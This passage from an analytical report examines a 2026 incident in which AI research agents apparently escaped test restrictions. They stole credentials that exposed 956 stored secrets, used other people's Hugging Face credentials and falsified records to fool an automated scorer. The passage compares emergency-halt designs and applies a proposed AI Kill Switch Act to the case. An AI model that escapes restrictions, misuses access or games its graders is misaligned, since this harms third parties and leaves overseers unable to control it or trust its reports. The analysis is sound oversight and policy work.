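It is much less certain that the official would have used it. OpenAI's staff had looked at the June warning and let the test continue. In July the company could have truthfully reported that it had found the problem, rebuilt the service and told the software's maker about the flaw. Most officials would probably have accepted that. To justify a halt, an official would have had to see that agents had repeatedly escaped their restrictions and that each repair addressed only the latest method.

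### A provisional halt that a person must confirm

The third design uses the same signal as the automatic halt, but its halt lapses after 72 hours unless someone confirms it. The halt would have begun at an estimated 00:06 on 8 July, just after 5 p.m. on a Tuesday in San Francisco.

If the person on call had confirmed the halt, it would probably have prevented the attack. If that person had lifted it, which the June decision suggests was quite possible, the attack would have gone ahead a little later. If nobody had answered, the halt would have lapsed at 00:06 on 11 July. The agents would then have had to start again, which by a rough estimate would have delayed the attack from 11 July to 14 July. The delay would have helped only if somebody had used it to investigate.

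The question staff must answer matters as much as how long the halt lasts. In June, on-call staff considered whether they had to stop the test, whereas under OpenAI's new procedure they consider whether the alarm is false. The most serious alerts now summon staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

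If the new question had been in use on 27 June, the test would probably have been stopped two weeks before the attack, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. On 19 July, it would have led to a pause by an estimated 12:33, half an hour after the alert. Staff actually began stopping the runs at 17:37. At 14:43, while staff were still investigating, agents stole credentials that let them read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's own systems.

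OpenAI similarly estimates that its new monitoring, which uses AI to read the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate after studying the attack, so it is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different one.

### A night when the same signal is harmless

OpenAI allowed some of its research runs to use the internet, with restrictions that varied by type of work. Suppose an engineer correctly gives a batch of runs internet access but forgets to update the list the rule uses. When an agent opens a public web page just after 5 p.m., the signal is the same as on 8 July, even though the agent's access is authorized.

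To compare the costs, suppose that each hour of halted testing wastes $100,000 of computing and staff time. This and the other figures in the comparison are invented.

- The automatic halt lasts until engineers arrive at 9 the next morning, about 16 hours later, and costs $1.6 million.
- The official hears about it days later or not at all, so there is no halt and almost no cost.
- The provisional halt lasts two hours, until the person on call checks the permissions and lifts it, and costs $200,000. If nobody answers before morning, it costs as much as the automatic one.

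Suppose a real attack costs $50 million, including the clean-up, though no published estimate exists for the July attack. Suppose also that an automatic halt always prevents an attack, that an official always acts too late, and that the person on call wrongly lifts half of the provisional halts triggered by real attacks. Let f be the number of harmless nights for every real attack.

| Design | Estimated result on 8 July | Cost of one harmless night | Total cost per real attack |
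|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic halt | Attack prevented | $1.6 million | 1.6f million |
| Official's declaration, no early reports | Attack not prevented | Almost none | $50 million |
| Provisional halt | Prevented if confirmed, otherwise delayed | $0.2 million | 25 + 0.2f million |

The automatic halt leads to the smallest losses if there are fewer than about 18 harmless nights per attack. Between 18 and 125, the provisional halt does, and above 125, waiting for the official does. If the person on call wrongly lifted only a tenth of the genuine halts, the provisional halt would lead to smaller losses than the automatic one from about four harmless nights per attack.

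Only OpenAI could estimate f, and probably not well, because it did not notice some of the real cases until it investigated. The more harmless nights there are, the more likely the person on call is to lift a warranted halt out of habit. A more accurate list of permissions would improve both designs, since each mistake in the list can cause a false activation.

Even a perfect list would miss some emergencies. On 26 May, agents with permitted internet access found other people's Hugging Face credentials online and used them to create files and a small application on the platform. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July attack. A rule triggered only by forbidden connections would have missed the May incident, so the sensor also has to monitor what agents do with permitted access.

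### Whether the AI Kill Switch Act would cover it

The AI Kill Switch Act was not law in July 2026, so the Homeland Security Secretary could not have used it, but the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives can be applied to the attack. The attack does not meet the bill's harm threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, because nobody died and no published figure puts the damage near $100 million. It could still count as loss of control or concealment, neither of which requires a minimum level of harm.

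The agents' behaviour fits the definition of loss of control quite well. They pursued a goal that OpenAI did not intend, and the bill gives altering safety restrictions without permission as an example. The definition does not require malice, so it doesn't matter that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

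Concealment is harder to establish. The agents falsified records to deceive an automated scorer, which may not count as a "monitoring or shutdown mechanism" under the bill. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. The two accounts may refer to different records, and a Secretary relying on concealment would have to determine whether they do.

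The main obstacle is the bill's exclusion of "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that ExploitGym was a structured test and that everything the agents did came from trying to pass it. The wording helps the company because the exclusion could cover tests run outside a controlled environment. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods, so "other" structured testing must include tests that lack at least one of those features.

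The opposing argument is that the exclusion covers the test but not what the agents did outside it. The question under the bill is whether an occurrence was "outside of" testing, and this one took place on the servers of a company that had not agreed to be tested. OpenAI itself says that the agents acted beyond the scope it intended. On OpenAI's reading, a developer could avoid the law for almost any accident by showing that a test had started it, so the exclusion would cover some of the most dangerous cases.

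The second reading fits the bill's purpose better, but a court could reasonably adopt the first because the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". Congress could settle the question by limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays within a controlled environment.

The definition of a covered company creates another dispute. The company must make "such technology" available to third parties and have earned the required $500 million from it the year before. OpenAI could argue that the research model was never for sale and that GPT-5.6, released in 2026, earned nothing in 2025. On that reading, neither model could make OpenAI a covered company in July.

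The Secretary could answer that OpenAI qualifies through its older commercial models, if they cost and earned enough. The bill defines the technology itself only by the cost of the computing used to develop it, not by whether it has customers. Once a company qualifies, an incident could count if it involves any of the company's systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI has not published the research model's cost. The Secretary would also have to update both definitions by rule every year, and could use those updates to include internal models explicitly.

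The bill may cover the May warning more clearly than the July attack. Agents reached the internet without permission during training, and the exclusion mentions testing but not training. If OpenAI was a covered company and the internal team's knowledge counted as the company's, a report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the attack, and the Secretary could have ordered a halt in that time. A report on the July attack would have been due on 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI's discovery on 20 July, and by then the company had already shut the models down.
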